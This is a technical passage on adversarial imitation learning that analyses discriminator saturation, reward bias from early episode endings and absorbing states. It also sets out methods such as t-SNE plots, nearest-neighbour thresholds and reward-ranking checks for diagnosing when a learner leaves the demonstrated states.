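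At γ = 0.5 this limit is 0.347, the value for learners one and two. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.686, so a shared start makes little difference to the maximum. The limit applies only to states. The expert steps right from 0 and both learners step left, so neither learner shares a state-action pair with the expert, even at the start. With a discriminator D(s, a), each learner's divergence is log 2 and its GAIL return is exactly 0.

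### Perfect discriminators

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, established when a discriminator can separate two distributions without error. They proved two main results:

- If the supports lie in two disjoint compact sets, which are closed and bounded, a smooth optimal discriminator exists that has accuracy 1 and zero gradient on both sets.
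- Perfect accuracy is also possible when the supports lie in two closed manifolds, such as curves or surfaces in a larger space, that may intersect. Neither manifold may have full dimension, the two must not "perfectly align", and each distribution must be continuous on its manifold. The discriminator is then smooth with zero gradient at almost every point of both manifolds.

Two manifolds perfectly align if they meet somewhere without crossing transversally, as when two curves in a plane touch tangentially. An arbitrarily small random shift removes such contact with probability 1. Under the manifold conditions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, no matter how close the manifolds are.

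Arjovsky and Bottou froze an image generator after 1, 10 or 25 passes through its training data and trained a discriminator from scratch against each version. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero in every case, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, which produced good images. Its accuracy sometimes reached 1 in fewer than 50 iterations.

The theorems' conditions do not hold in every imitation problem. If the expert and the learner start from the same states, a state discriminator cannot separate them there, although the theorems can still apply to later parts of their episodes. If the discriminator receives state-action pairs, the learner's exploration noise makes perfect separation from a deterministic expert possible even when their states match. A rule that accepts only the expert's exact actions makes no errors, though a smooth network can only approximate it.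 The manifold theorem does not cover this case because the noise can give the learner's pairs full dimension.

The effect on training also differs from that in image generation. An image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the image. If the discriminator is within ε of the perfect one in both value and slope, the gradient of log(1 − D) that reaches the generator is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how strongly the images respond to the generator's weights, so a better discriminator leaves the generator less gradient to learn from. GAIL's policy update does not use this slope, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. It uses the reward values at the states the learner visited, and imitation becomes difficult because a perfect discriminator makes all those values the same.

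### What a constant reward teaches

Policy gradient methods, which include the one in GAIL, change the policy's weights θ in the direction

E[Σ_t ∇_θ log π(a_t|s_t) G_t],

where G_t is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards. Suppose every reward is a constant c and every episode lasts T steps. Then G_t = c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1−t)), which depends on the time but not on the action. The average over actions at any state therefore contains the factor

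Σ_a π(a|s) ∇_θ log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇_θ π(a|s) = ∇_θ 1 = 0.

The expected update is zero whatever the value of c. Individual updates still move the policy because each uses a finite sample of actions, but this movement is noise. If λ > 0, GAIL's entropy term also makes the policy more random.

A constant reward c is no longer neutral if episodes can end early. The discounted total over T steps is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which increases with T when c is positive and decreases when c is negative. If γ = 0.99 and the discriminator always outputs 0.5, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.693 per step. A robot whose episode ends with a fall at step 20 then gets a total of 12.6, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps gets 69.3. With log D as the reward, the totals are −12.6 and −69.3, so falling early gives the higher total.

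*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The learner used no demonstrations, only GAIL's positive reward with an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5. It scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning. A rising score on a task that rewards staying upright is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

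A positive reward can also prevent the learner from finishing a task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives another example, in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move back is outside the expert's support and earns 0 under GAIL. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2 and 2/3 for the move to the goal, which gives rewards of 0.693 and 1.099. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the learner's. A zero reward outside the support does not deter the learner if leaving the support lets it collect a positive reward again.

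One proposed solution is a reward that can be positive or negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls such rewards unbiased and reports that they let an agent imitate the expert on tasks with one or several ways to end. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) illustrates why with an oracle that gives +R for the expert's action and −R for any other, so that loops and shortcuts receive less total reward than the expert's route.

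This argument assumes that the learner has found some of the expert's actions. If it has found none, every step costs R and the best available choice is to end the episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* makes the same objection to AIRL: early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so the rewards are mostly negative. With an optimal discriminator, this bias persists until the two occupancy measures match. The average of AIRL's reward over the learner's own occupancy measure is

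Σ ρ_π log(ρ_E/ρ_π) = −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E),

which is never positive and equals zero only at an exact match. A "neutral" reward is thus least neutral when the support mismatch is large.

Chirra and colleagues' benchmark results fit this account. On simulated bodies with fixed episodes of 1,000 steps, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL. On small arcade games where episodes could end early, AIRL and the GAIL heuristic both did poorly, which the team thinks is probably because the rewards were mostly negative. The games also differ from the simulated bodies in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of early endings.

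### A learned reward for the end of an episode

Most implementations stop adding rewards when an episode ends. This is equivalent to paying zero forever afterwards, which is attractive next to negative rewards and unattractive next to positive ones. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) replaces this built-in zero with a learned reward. When an episode ends, the learner enters an absorbing state, s_a, that it can never leave. The return from the last real step becomes

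R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ).

DAC adds an input to the state that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and sets all other inputs to 0 in the absorbing state. It appends absorbing transitions to both the demonstrations and the learner's episodes, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes end too. Learning the value estimates from these added transitions proved much more stable than computing the formula directly.

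If the reward is a constant c everywhere, including the absorbing state s_a, every policy has return c/(1 − γ) and the length of the episode no longer matters. The fix also removes the incentive to loop in the three-state example. The expert spends most of its discounted time in s_a, so reaching that state sooner increases the return. With GAIL's reward and the optimal discriminator for the looping learner, the expert's route scores about 70.0 and the loop about 69.0.

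DAC learned two simulated robot-arm tasks from human demonstrations. Using GAIL's positive reward without absorbing states failed completely on the same tasks with 600 demonstrations. DAC's published algorithm also uses AIRL's reward formula, so the absorbing state may not explain the whole difference.

The program must distinguish episodes that ended in a fall from those that ran out of time. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) object in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this requires extra information from the environment, such as its time limit. Absorbing states also leave the support mismatch in place. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state after a fall is a learner-only state. AIRL then gives it a very negative reward at every later step, which penalizes falling. GAIL's reward there tends to 0, much as it did before absorbing states were added.

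### When a trained discriminator still guides the learner

GAIL works on many tasks despite these results, partly because its discriminator is never optimal. Ho and Ermon take one gradient step on the discriminator for each policy step. Chirra and colleagues recorded the discriminator's estimates of ℓ during training. Most were between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2. Those values correspond to outputs of roughly 0.12 to 0.5, far from saturation. Their discriminator had a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in its output, so the measurements show that a regularised discriminator can give graded rewards to a learner that is still imperfect, but not that the true supports overlapped.

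A smooth network also generalises beyond its training points, as *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) observes of parametric discriminators. In the line example, suppose the discriminator can only fit a logit of the form wx, where x is the position. The data make w positive because the expert is on the right and the learner on the left. With w = 1, GAIL's reward rises towards the expert, from 0.13 at −2 to 0.31 at −1, so learner two now receives 1.01 and learner one only 0.91.

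Further training can flatten that slope. A larger w always separates the two sides better, so no finite w is optimal. At w = 10, the rewards at −1 and −2 are both below 0.0001. The slope can also lead the learner past the expert, because a linear logit gives +10 a higher reward than +2. If +10 represented a fall, its reward would stay high until the learner had gone there and supplied counterexamples.

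This correction is part of how adversarial training explores. When the learner visits a state often, the discriminator learns to give it a low score, so less-visited states earn relatively more reward. Wang and colleagues describe this changing reward as an exploration mechanism and attribute GAIL's success with few demonstrations to it. AIRL's objective has a similar effect. Minimising KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) is the same as maximising the average of log ρ_E over the learner's states plus the entropy of ρ_π, and the entropy term favours spreading visits over more states.

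On the line, learner one starts next to +1. If exploration noise moves it one step right, it reaches a demonstrated state where the discriminator's output is high, and the next policy update makes that step more likely. A shared start helps in general because every episode begins in a demonstrated state, with the expert's next state only one step away. The learner can then match more of the demonstration, a few steps at a time.

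Diwan and colleagues argue that the discriminator's shifting decision boundary makes rewards unpredictable, so the policy keeps pursuing a target that has since changed. Their frozen-policy experiment with AMP is consistent with this. Exploration therefore has to find expert states before the rewards for nearby states change much from those the policy last learned from.

That becomes unlikely when the next demonstrated state requires a long, precise sequence of actions. If reaching it takes ten correct moves in a row, each with three options, and any mistake leads to a fall, uniformly random exploration succeeds once in 59,049 attempts on average. If the discriminator already classifies every intermediate state as the learner's, the learner gets no extra reward for getting halfway. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting reward as tiny and uninformative, and say it slows training considerably.

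The walking robot that falls at step 20 is between these cases. If the simulation continues after the fall, the robot spends most of its time on the floor, where a well-trained discriminator gives an almost constant reward. It therefore has to learn from the first 20 steps, where its poses are still close to the expert's and a slightly better step can lead to another demonstrated pose. If its motors are too weak for the expert's fast strides, this improvement stops before the robot can match the expert.

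## How to compare the learner's visited states with the demonstrations

A learner can score badly whether or not it has left the demonstrated states. For example, a robot that falls at step 20 and one that shuffles slowly through expert-like poses may both score badly, but they need different repairs. Comparing the visited states with the demonstrated ones shows which has happened. Researchers often start with a t-SNE plot, which is quick to make but easy to misread. Simple measurements can then estimate the size of the mismatch.

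### Making a t-SNE plot

The comparison should use the discriminator's own inputs. If it receives state-action pairs or transitions, each plotted point should be a pair or a transition. For single states, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run saved policies from several stages of training and several training seeds, and store the states they visit. Fresh episodes are better than the replay buffer, which still contains the states of old policies. *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control* (2022) plotted buffer states from a single seed, so its plots cannot separate the effect of the exploration method from the luck of one run.
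2. Keep whole expert episodes out of the discriminator's training data and give them their own colour. They show where a perfect copy of the expert would land.
3. Scale the features. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, warn that changing a feature's unit can strongly affect the geometry of the data. A simple choice is to divide each feature by its standard deviation over the expert's states. If the expert's torso height has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a torso one metre lower is then 50 units away. Leave out features that should not matter, such as the distance walked so far.
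4. Fit one embedding to all the states together, because positions from separate fits are not comparable. Adding the learner's states to a finished expert map is also risky. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, place each new point at the median position of its ten nearest neighbours on the map, and warn that points without a good match can land in misleading places. A robot on the floor would land among whichever expert poses happened to be nearest.
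5. Take equal numbers of states from each source. Kobak and Berens found that a small, isolated group can end up in the middle of the plot. Draw the points in random order so that one colour does not hide another.
6. Repeat the fit with several random seeds and several values of the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that attract each point. Values between 5 and 50 are typical. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), 500 points from a single Gaussian distribution appeared to form distinct clusters at perplexity 2.
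7. Colour one copy of the plot by source and another by time step. The second copy shows whether the learner departs from the expert immediately or late in the episode.

Any preprocessing must also be fitted to both datasets together. The 2022 exploration study embedded its two datasets together, but first reduced each one separately with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. The same state could therefore have different coordinates in each dataset before the embedding was computed.

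### What t-SNE optimises

t-SNE first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For the original points x_i and x_j,

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

The algorithm chooses a separate width σ_i for each point, so that the effective number of neighbours matches the perplexity. It then combines the two directions into p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. For positions y_i on the plane, the corresponding quantity is

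q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹.

Finally, the algorithm moves the points to reduce KL(P‖Q), the KL divergence between these two sets of values. Several natural readings of the plot are wrong because of how these formulas work.

Distances between clusters carry little information. Points 10 widths apart and points 100 widths apart both have a p_ij of almost zero, so the objective barely distinguishes them. States where the robot leans too far and states where it lies on its back could form two clusters equally far from the expert's.

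The size and density of a cluster are just as unreliable, because σ_i is larger where points are sparse. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they appeared about the same size in the plot. The states from an expert's consistent gait and a learner's flailing could therefore cover similar areas.

Gaps in a t-SNE plot can also look wider than they are. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ_i²), so the plot does not change. Suppose points are 1 apart within clusters and 3 apart between them. Adding C = 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44, which differ by only 4 per cent, but the plot is identical. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a perfectly clustered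 plot can come from data with almost no cluster separation. The paper's exact construction needs about as many dimensions as points, so it is a greater concern for image features than for a 17-number robot state.

t-SNE can also make the opposite error of hiding real outliers, which matters more when looking for support mismatch. The probabilities p(j|i) sum to one for every point i, so even a very remote point has neighbours that attract it. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary records. They call t-SNE the wrong tool for detecting outliers. It could similarly plot a few disastrous falls inside the expert's cluster.

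Neither separate islands nor mixed colours therefore prove whether two supports overlap. The held-out expert episodes provide a partial check. If each of them also forms its own island, the plot is separating individual episodes, which would happen even with a perfect learner. A PCA plot also helps because it tends to keep distant points far apart, although states that overlap in its first two components may differ in later ones.

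These misreadings are common in published work. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts often interpreted distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve them. In reinforcement learning, *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots visited states with t-SNE and claims in the captions that the distance between points represents the difference between states.

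### Two published plots

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, used the same t-SNE mapping to plot two sets of states from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One set came from expert demonstrations and the other from DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action in states the learner visits. Both sets used the same number of expert labels. DAgger's states filled regions at the top and middle of the plot that contained no states from the demonstrations. Over ten trials, policies trained on the demonstrations earned an average reward of 1,320, and policies trained on DAgger's data earned 2,470.

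The plot is good evidence that DAgger collected different states, and the rewards show that its dataset was more useful for training. But we don't know how far the new states are from the expert's, or how much of the reward difference they caused. Without held-out expert episodes, we also can't tell whether more demonstrations would have filled some of the same regions. DAgger's data accumulate over many rounds, so the plot shows states from a series of learners rather than from the final one.

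In *Planning for Sample Efficient Imitation Learning*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2022) compared a single learner's states with an expert's at several points in training. Their method, which combines an adversarial reward with a search over possible future actions, controlled a simulated walker from camera images. They converted all the images into features using the image-processing network from step 100,000, then plotted one expert episode together with learner episodes from steps 0, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. The expert's states formed a ring, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its repeating gait, and the learner's states gradually approached this ring.

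Using one network for every stage was sound, since features from different networks would not be comparable. The trend also agrees with the learner's final score, which averaged 98 per cent of the expert's over three seeds. But the plot has only one episode per stage, and it shows similarity in learned features, which may omit details of the robot's state. A state far from the ring can also be close to the demonstrations, because the walker starts on the ground in this version of the task and the expert's own episode includes getting up before the cycle begins.

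### Nearest-neighbour distance

A more direct measure is the distance from each learner state to the nearest demonstrated state, calculated from the scaled features and not from positions on a plot:

d(s) = min_i ‖s − s_i‖, where the s_i are the demonstrated states.

It is difficult to decide what counts as far from the demonstrations. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) set the threshold at three times the average nearest-neighbour distance within the demonstrations. This is easy to calculate, but the factor of three does not correspond to a known false-alarm rate. Setting the threshold from the distances between held-out expert episodes and the demonstrations provides such a rate.

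Suppose an experimenter has twelve expert episodes of the walking robot, each with 1,000 recorded states. Eight episodes form the reference set. The experimenter measures d(s) for the 4,000 held-out states in the other four and uses the 95th percentile, 0.80, as a threshold. If the learner behaves like the expert, about 5 per cent of its states should exceed this threshold. Of 10,000 states from the learner, 4,200 (42 per cent) exceed it.

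Some of these are false alarms. Assuming that 5 per cent of the learner's expert-like states exceed the threshold and all of its other states do, the share x of other states satisfies 0.05(1 − x) + x = 0.42, so x = 0.39. If some of the other states fall below the threshold, x is larger. Therefore, apart from sampling error, at least 39 per cent of the learner's states are unlike the expert's.

If the experimenter instead pools all 12,000 expert states and holds out a random third, 8 out of 9 held-out states have an adjacent state in the reference set, and consecutive states are nearly identical. Almost all the others have a reference state two steps away. If the robot's state changes by about 0.12 per step, the 95th percentile drops to about 0.24. This threshold reflects how far the robot moves in two steps, not how much expert episodes differ.

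| Expert data held out | Threshold | Held-out states above it | States of a new expert episode above it | Learner's states above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | 0.80 | 5% | about 5% | 42% |
| Single states | 0.24 | 5% | 60% | 81% |

Holding out single states makes the test appear calibrated, but it rejects 60 per cent of the states in a new expert episode. It would reject a similar share of states from a learner that copied the expert perfectly. The rule from 2014 has a similar weakness when episodes are densely recorded. Most nearest neighbours here are one step away, so its threshold would be at most about 0.36.

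*Rewind-IL* (2026) describes conformal prediction, which uses held-out scores to set a threshold that a new sample's score stays below with a chosen probability. This guarantee requires the samples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. States within an episode are not exchangeable because each transition depends on everything before it, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates by whole trajectories.

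Even with whole episodes held out, the 4,000 distances come from only four independent runs, so the 5 per cent rate is approximate. An experimenter with only four demonstrations can hold out each one in turn and measure it against the other three. The learner's distances must then use reference sets of the same size, because adding reference states can shorten the distance to the nearest one but never lengthen it.

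The choice of calibration states also matters. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also measures distance to the expert's nearest states, but it calibrates on states visited by the initial learner. This suits its purpose of limiting expert queries, but it would be a mistake for diagnosis, because falls would look normal if the initial learner fell constantly.

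All these distances are measured from the learner's states, so they detect only learner states outside the expert's support. To find expert states that the learner misses, the experimenter measures the distance from each held-out expert state to the nearest learner state. This second test would detect a learner that copies only the slowest of several gaits, which would pass the first test because its states are all close to expert states.

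### Density scores, occupancy maps and Wasserstein distance

Another approach is to fit a probability density p(s) to the expert's states and give each learner state the energy −log p(s), which is high where expert states are rare. The threshold again comes from held-out episodes. Unlike the nearest-neighbour distance, which can be small near a single unusual demonstration, the density reflects how common a state is.

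The result depends heavily on the shape of the fitted density. A single Gaussian is the simplest choice, but it fits walking poorly because a repeating gait traces a closed loop. Suppose the expert's states lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. The fitted Gaussian has its mean at the centre and a variance of ½ in each direction, so its energy at distance r from the centre is r² plus a constant. The energy is lowest at the centre, where the expert never goes, so a learner stuck there would score as more typical than the expert. A mixture of several Gaussians can follow the loop but needs more data to fit.

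Occupancy maps use a few coordinates with a clear physical meaning. For the walking robot, these could be torso height and forward speed. The experimenter divides the plane into cells and compares the share of time each policy spends in each cell. *Social NCE* (2020) did this over 500 test episodes for a robot moving through a crowd, using one coordinate, the robot's distance to the nearest person. The expert almost never came very close to anyone. A learner trained by ordinary imitation spent less time than the expert at around 1 metre and more time at less than 0.5 metres, which is dangerously close.

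Such a map shows what kind of mismatch has occurred, on axes that have units. A clear difference on the map proves that the full distributions differ, but the policies may also differ in a coordinate that the map omits, so agreement proves little. The result also depends on how time steps are weighted. A robot that falls at step 20 of 1,000 spends 98 per cent of its steps on the floor, but those steps carry only 82 per cent of the total weight when discounted at γ = 0.99.

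The Wasserstein distance summarises the comparison in one number. With two samples of equal size, the calculation pairs each learner state with a different expert state so that the total distance is as small as possible, then averages the distances between the pairs. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) used it to compare the states visited in training and evaluation on Hopper and two other simulated bodies.

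The Wasserstein distance needs a baseline, because two finite samples from the same expert also have a positive distance between them. The experimenter can calculate this baseline from two separate sets of expert episodes, each as large as the learner's sample. Because the distance is an average, different patterns of mismatch can produce the same value. The distance is 2 if all the learner's states are 2 units away from the expert's, and also if 10 per cent are 20 units away and the rest match exactly. It also doesn't show whether the learner visited new states or missed demonstrated ones.

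### The time of first exit

The time of first exit measures when the learner leaves the demonstrated states, which none of these averages does. It is the first step t at which d(s_t) exceeds a threshold. If the walking robot typically exits at step 14 and falls at step 20, the problem starts at least six steps before the fall.

The per-state threshold of 0.80 is unsuitable here because it flags about 5 per cent of expert states, or about 50 in a 1,000-step episode. If the alarms were independent, 64 per cent of expert episodes would be marked as having left the demonstrated states by step 20. A better threshold uses the largest distance in each held-out episode. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this as a simple but conservative way to limit false alarms over a whole run.

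*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) shows how many episodes this takes. It sets its threshold at the highest score recorded in any of 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is exchangeable with them, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. With four held-out episodes, the chance would be 1 in 5. Any report of exit times should also include the number of episodes that never exit, since leaving them out would make the typical exit look too early.

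### Harmless novelty and harmful drift

A state can be new without being bad, as when a learner takes slightly longer strides than the expert but walks just as far. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a robot monitor that makes this distinction. The monitor first flags unusual observations using a threshold calibrated on demonstrations. It then uses a model that interprets images and text to discard those that don't threaten the task, such as harmless changes in the scene.

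In simulation, the outcome of the task is usually easier to measure. The measure should not come from the discriminator, because its reliability is in doubt. For the walking robot, it could be whether the robot covers the expert's usual distance without falling. Suppose 60 of 100 learner episodes leave the demonstrated states. If 57 of these 60 succeed, along with 38 of the other 40, both groups have a success rate of 95 per cent, and leaving the demonstrated states appears harmless. If only 12 of the 60 succeed, and still 38 of the other 40, leaving the demonstrated states is strongly associated with failure.

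How d(s_t) changes after the exit helps explain this association. In a recovery, the distance rises and then returns below the threshold. In harmful drift, it typically keeps rising until the robot falls, or stays high while the robot lies on the floor. A steady, moderately high distance with good task performance suggests a gait that differs from the demonstrations but works.

Even if falls are associated with leaving the demonstrated states, the new states may not have caused them, because the robot may already have been falling when it left. If the expert controller is available, the experimenter can restart the simulator from the state where the learner first left the demonstrated states and let the expert take over. If the expert keeps walking, the state was recoverable and the learner's later actions caused the fall. If the expert also falls, the mistake probably came earlier, and repeating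 the test from earlier states can locate it.

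## How to test whether the learned reward still guides the learner

A learner outside the demonstrated states can still improve if better behaviour there earns more reward than worse behaviour. For the walking robot, a small stumble should earn more than a fall. Some checks of this ordering need only the training log or saved episodes. Others require more discriminator training, and the most compute-intensive require training a policy. It makes sense to start with the checks that need no further training, because they help to decide which of the others are worth running.

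### Why accuracy is not enough

Most training programs log the discriminator's accuracy, which is the share of samples it places on the correct side of 0.5. The policy update, however, depends on differences in reward between the learner's own states. Suppose the learner visits a good state, a mediocre one and a bad one, and four discriminators give them these logits:

| Discriminator | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Accuracy on these states | Ordering |
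|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −5 | 100% | Correct |
| B | −5 | −5 | −5 | 100% | None |
| C | −5 | −3 | −1 | 100% | Reversed |
| D | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0% | Correct |

A, B and C have the same accuracy, but A leads the learner towards the good state and C towards the bad one. D misclassifies all three states but still orders them correctly. If D also gives every expert sample a positive logit, its accuracy on a balanced dataset is 50 per cent.

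Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, found a similar disconnect. Their learner, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, had to put objects on a plate in simulation. The demonstrations came from a similar network that succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time, while the learner started at 26.2 per cent. When the discriminator took states and actions as inputs, its accuracy approached 99.8 per cent within a few steps, and the learner's success rate was 25.4 per cent. Weaker discriminator training lowered the accuracy to between 70 and 80 per cent, but success stayed at about 26 per cent. In a third version, the discriminator used only the arm's eight joint positions, and the reward formula was different. The discriminator's accuracy was about 78 per cent, and success was again 26.2 per cent.

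Success then rose to 68.8 per cent with the third version's discriminator settings and a policy learning rate 25 times higher. Making four passes over each batch of data instead of one in the second half of training raised it to 76.6 per cent. The reward may therefore have been usable all along, and the policy updates too small to benefit from it. A separate method that used the expert network's scores for each action supports this explanation, since it reached only 28.1 per cent at the low learning rate but 81.6 per cent at the higher one. However, these runs also differed in length and other settings, and Zhu and Wang tested only one task, without repeating the training over several seeds.

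### Scoring saved episodes

Testing whether the learned reward ranks episodes correctly requires a separate measure of performance, such as the distance the robot walks. The experimenter can take 40 recent learner episodes, which form 780 pairs, and calculate the share of pairs in which the episode with the longer walk also has the higher learned return. If the share is near 50 per cent, the reward carries little information about distance. If it is well below 50 per cent, the reward is misleading because it usually ranks the shorter walk higher.

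Episode length can distort this test, because even a constant positive reward ranks bad episodes below good ones if the bad ones end earlier. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that GAIL's positive reward performed much better than the alternatives on tasks with variable episode lengths, but only without absorbing states. The study therefore attributes much of that learning to reward bias. Comparing episode segments of equal length avoids the problem.

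*IQ-Learn* (2021) measured the correlation between learned and true episode rewards on Hopper. It was 0.99 for the paper's own method, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. Episode length may account for part of these figures. The correlation can also be high across episodes of widely varying quality even if the learned reward cannot rank episodes of similar quality. The learner needs that finer ranking to keep improving.

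If the true reward is known, one can compare it with the learned reward directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions that requires no policy training. In a maze task, learned rewards close to the true one by this distance produced policies with high returns. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) found that EPIC failed to predict returns when comparing learned rewards, because it evaluates them on transitions outside their training distribution. The paper's alternative, DARD, evaluates rewards on transitions close to a chosen set, so its result depends on that set. To diagnose a failing learner, one should take the set from the learner's recent episodes.

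Saved episodes can also show that the discriminator relies on an irrelevant cue. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block with two other blocks nearby. GAIL's discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It scored these demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 held-out ones below 0.5, so it classified new expert behaviour as the learner's.

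Another check is whether the discriminator can tell the learner's first few frames of each episode from the expert's. If it can, it is probably using something irrelevant, such as block positions or brightness, because little or no task behaviour has occurred by then. To test whether block positions were the cause, Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes from the positions in the demonstrations. This made the cue useless, and GAIL performed much better.

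### Perturbing expert data

An experimenter can create new states instead of waiting for the learner to visit them. Diwan and colleagues did this with AMP on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. At several points in training, they perturbed a large batch of expert transitions by increasing amounts and recorded the discriminator's output. The average output fell with distance from the expert data, which is the trend needed to guide a learner, but the standard deviation was large compared with the average at every distance.

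A large spread in the outputs at each distance makes comparisons between individual samples unreliable. Suppose the outputs at two distances follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the average is half a standard deviation lower at the farther distance. A random sample from the nearer group then scores higher than one from the farther group 64 per cent of the time. If the average is a full standard deviation lower, the figure is 76 per cent.

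Random perturbations can also create states that no policy would reach, such as one where a foot has sunk below the floor. The discriminator's output in those states is irrelevant to the learner, so the test is worth repeating on states the learner visited, sorted by their nearest-neighbour distance to the demonstrations.

### Varying one quantity in KlaskTron-IL

In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) instead varied a single physical quantity. They tested several imitation methods, mostly in simulation, on Klask, a two-player table game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The KlaskTron robot uses motors to move the pegs. The policy receives the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball, and outputs a velocity command.

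Sohm and colleagues first trained a behavioral clone on 27 minutes of human play, or about 80,000 time steps. Occupancy maps showed that the clone's peg gathered along the edges of the board, unlike the human players' pegs. They attribute this to covariate shift: once a collision pushes the peg into an unfamiliar region, the clone cannot recover and drifts to the wall.

More demonstrations did not close the gap to the expert. The team trained clones on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps from a synthetic expert, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At every size, the clones' goal difference was about 0.015 per episode below the expert's, with overlapping confidence intervals over five training seeds. Their predictions of the expert's actions on held-out states did improve, with the share of variance explained rising from 0.44 to 0.67. These results are consistent with compounding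 errors, but the team did not isolate the opponent's effect or repeat the comparison with other network architectures. On the physical robot, the clone trained on 5 million steps engaged the ball 31 per cent less often than the expert and took longer to return to it after losing contact.

GAIL's training looked healthy by comparison. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55 and 60 per cent, and its loss was about 0.68, just below the 0.693 of a discriminator that always outputs 0.5. But the resulting learner stayed passively near the centre of the board. It scored slightly more goals per self-play episode than the clone, 0.116 against 0.102, but its peg ended up in its own goal more often.

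To see what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took expert transitions and varied only the distance between the peg and the ball. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1). This ordering was sensible, because the synthetic expert had also earned extra reward for staying near the ball during its own training. But the logit only ranged from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to discriminator outputs between 0.50 and 0.52. With GAIL's usual formula, the reward would range from 0.693 to 0.739.

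A narrow range is not necessarily a problem, because multiplying every reward by ten would widen it without changing which policy is best. The range matters relative to everything else that changes the reward, including noise and the discriminator's other inputs. For example, if the speed of a command shifts the logit by 2, a shift of 0.09 from approaching the ball has little influence on the policy.

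In this experiment, the synthetic expert's commands stayed within ±0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL learner's were exactly ±1.0 on 99.65 per cent of steps. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have separated the two by action size alone. They therefore interpret the sweep as a measure of how the discriminator responds to the state, and don't claim that the narrow range caused the poor play or that GAIL has a fundamental limitation.

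The discriminator's accuracy of 55 to 60 per cent complicates this explanation, because a rule that assigned every command above 0.2 to the learner would correctly classify at least 99.65 per cent of the learner's steps and all of the synthetic expert's. The training set-up may have prevented the discriminator from making full use of that difference, since the program stopped updating it whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 75 per cent. Either way, accuracy near 50 per cent did not mean that the learner had matched the expert.

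Two further tests could separate these explanations. The first, which takes less compute, holds the state fixed and varies the command from 0.2 to 1.0. A change in the logit far greater than 0.09 would show that action size dominates the reward. The second repeats the training with the learner also limited to ±0.2. If the learner then plays well, the difference in action limits was probably an important cause.

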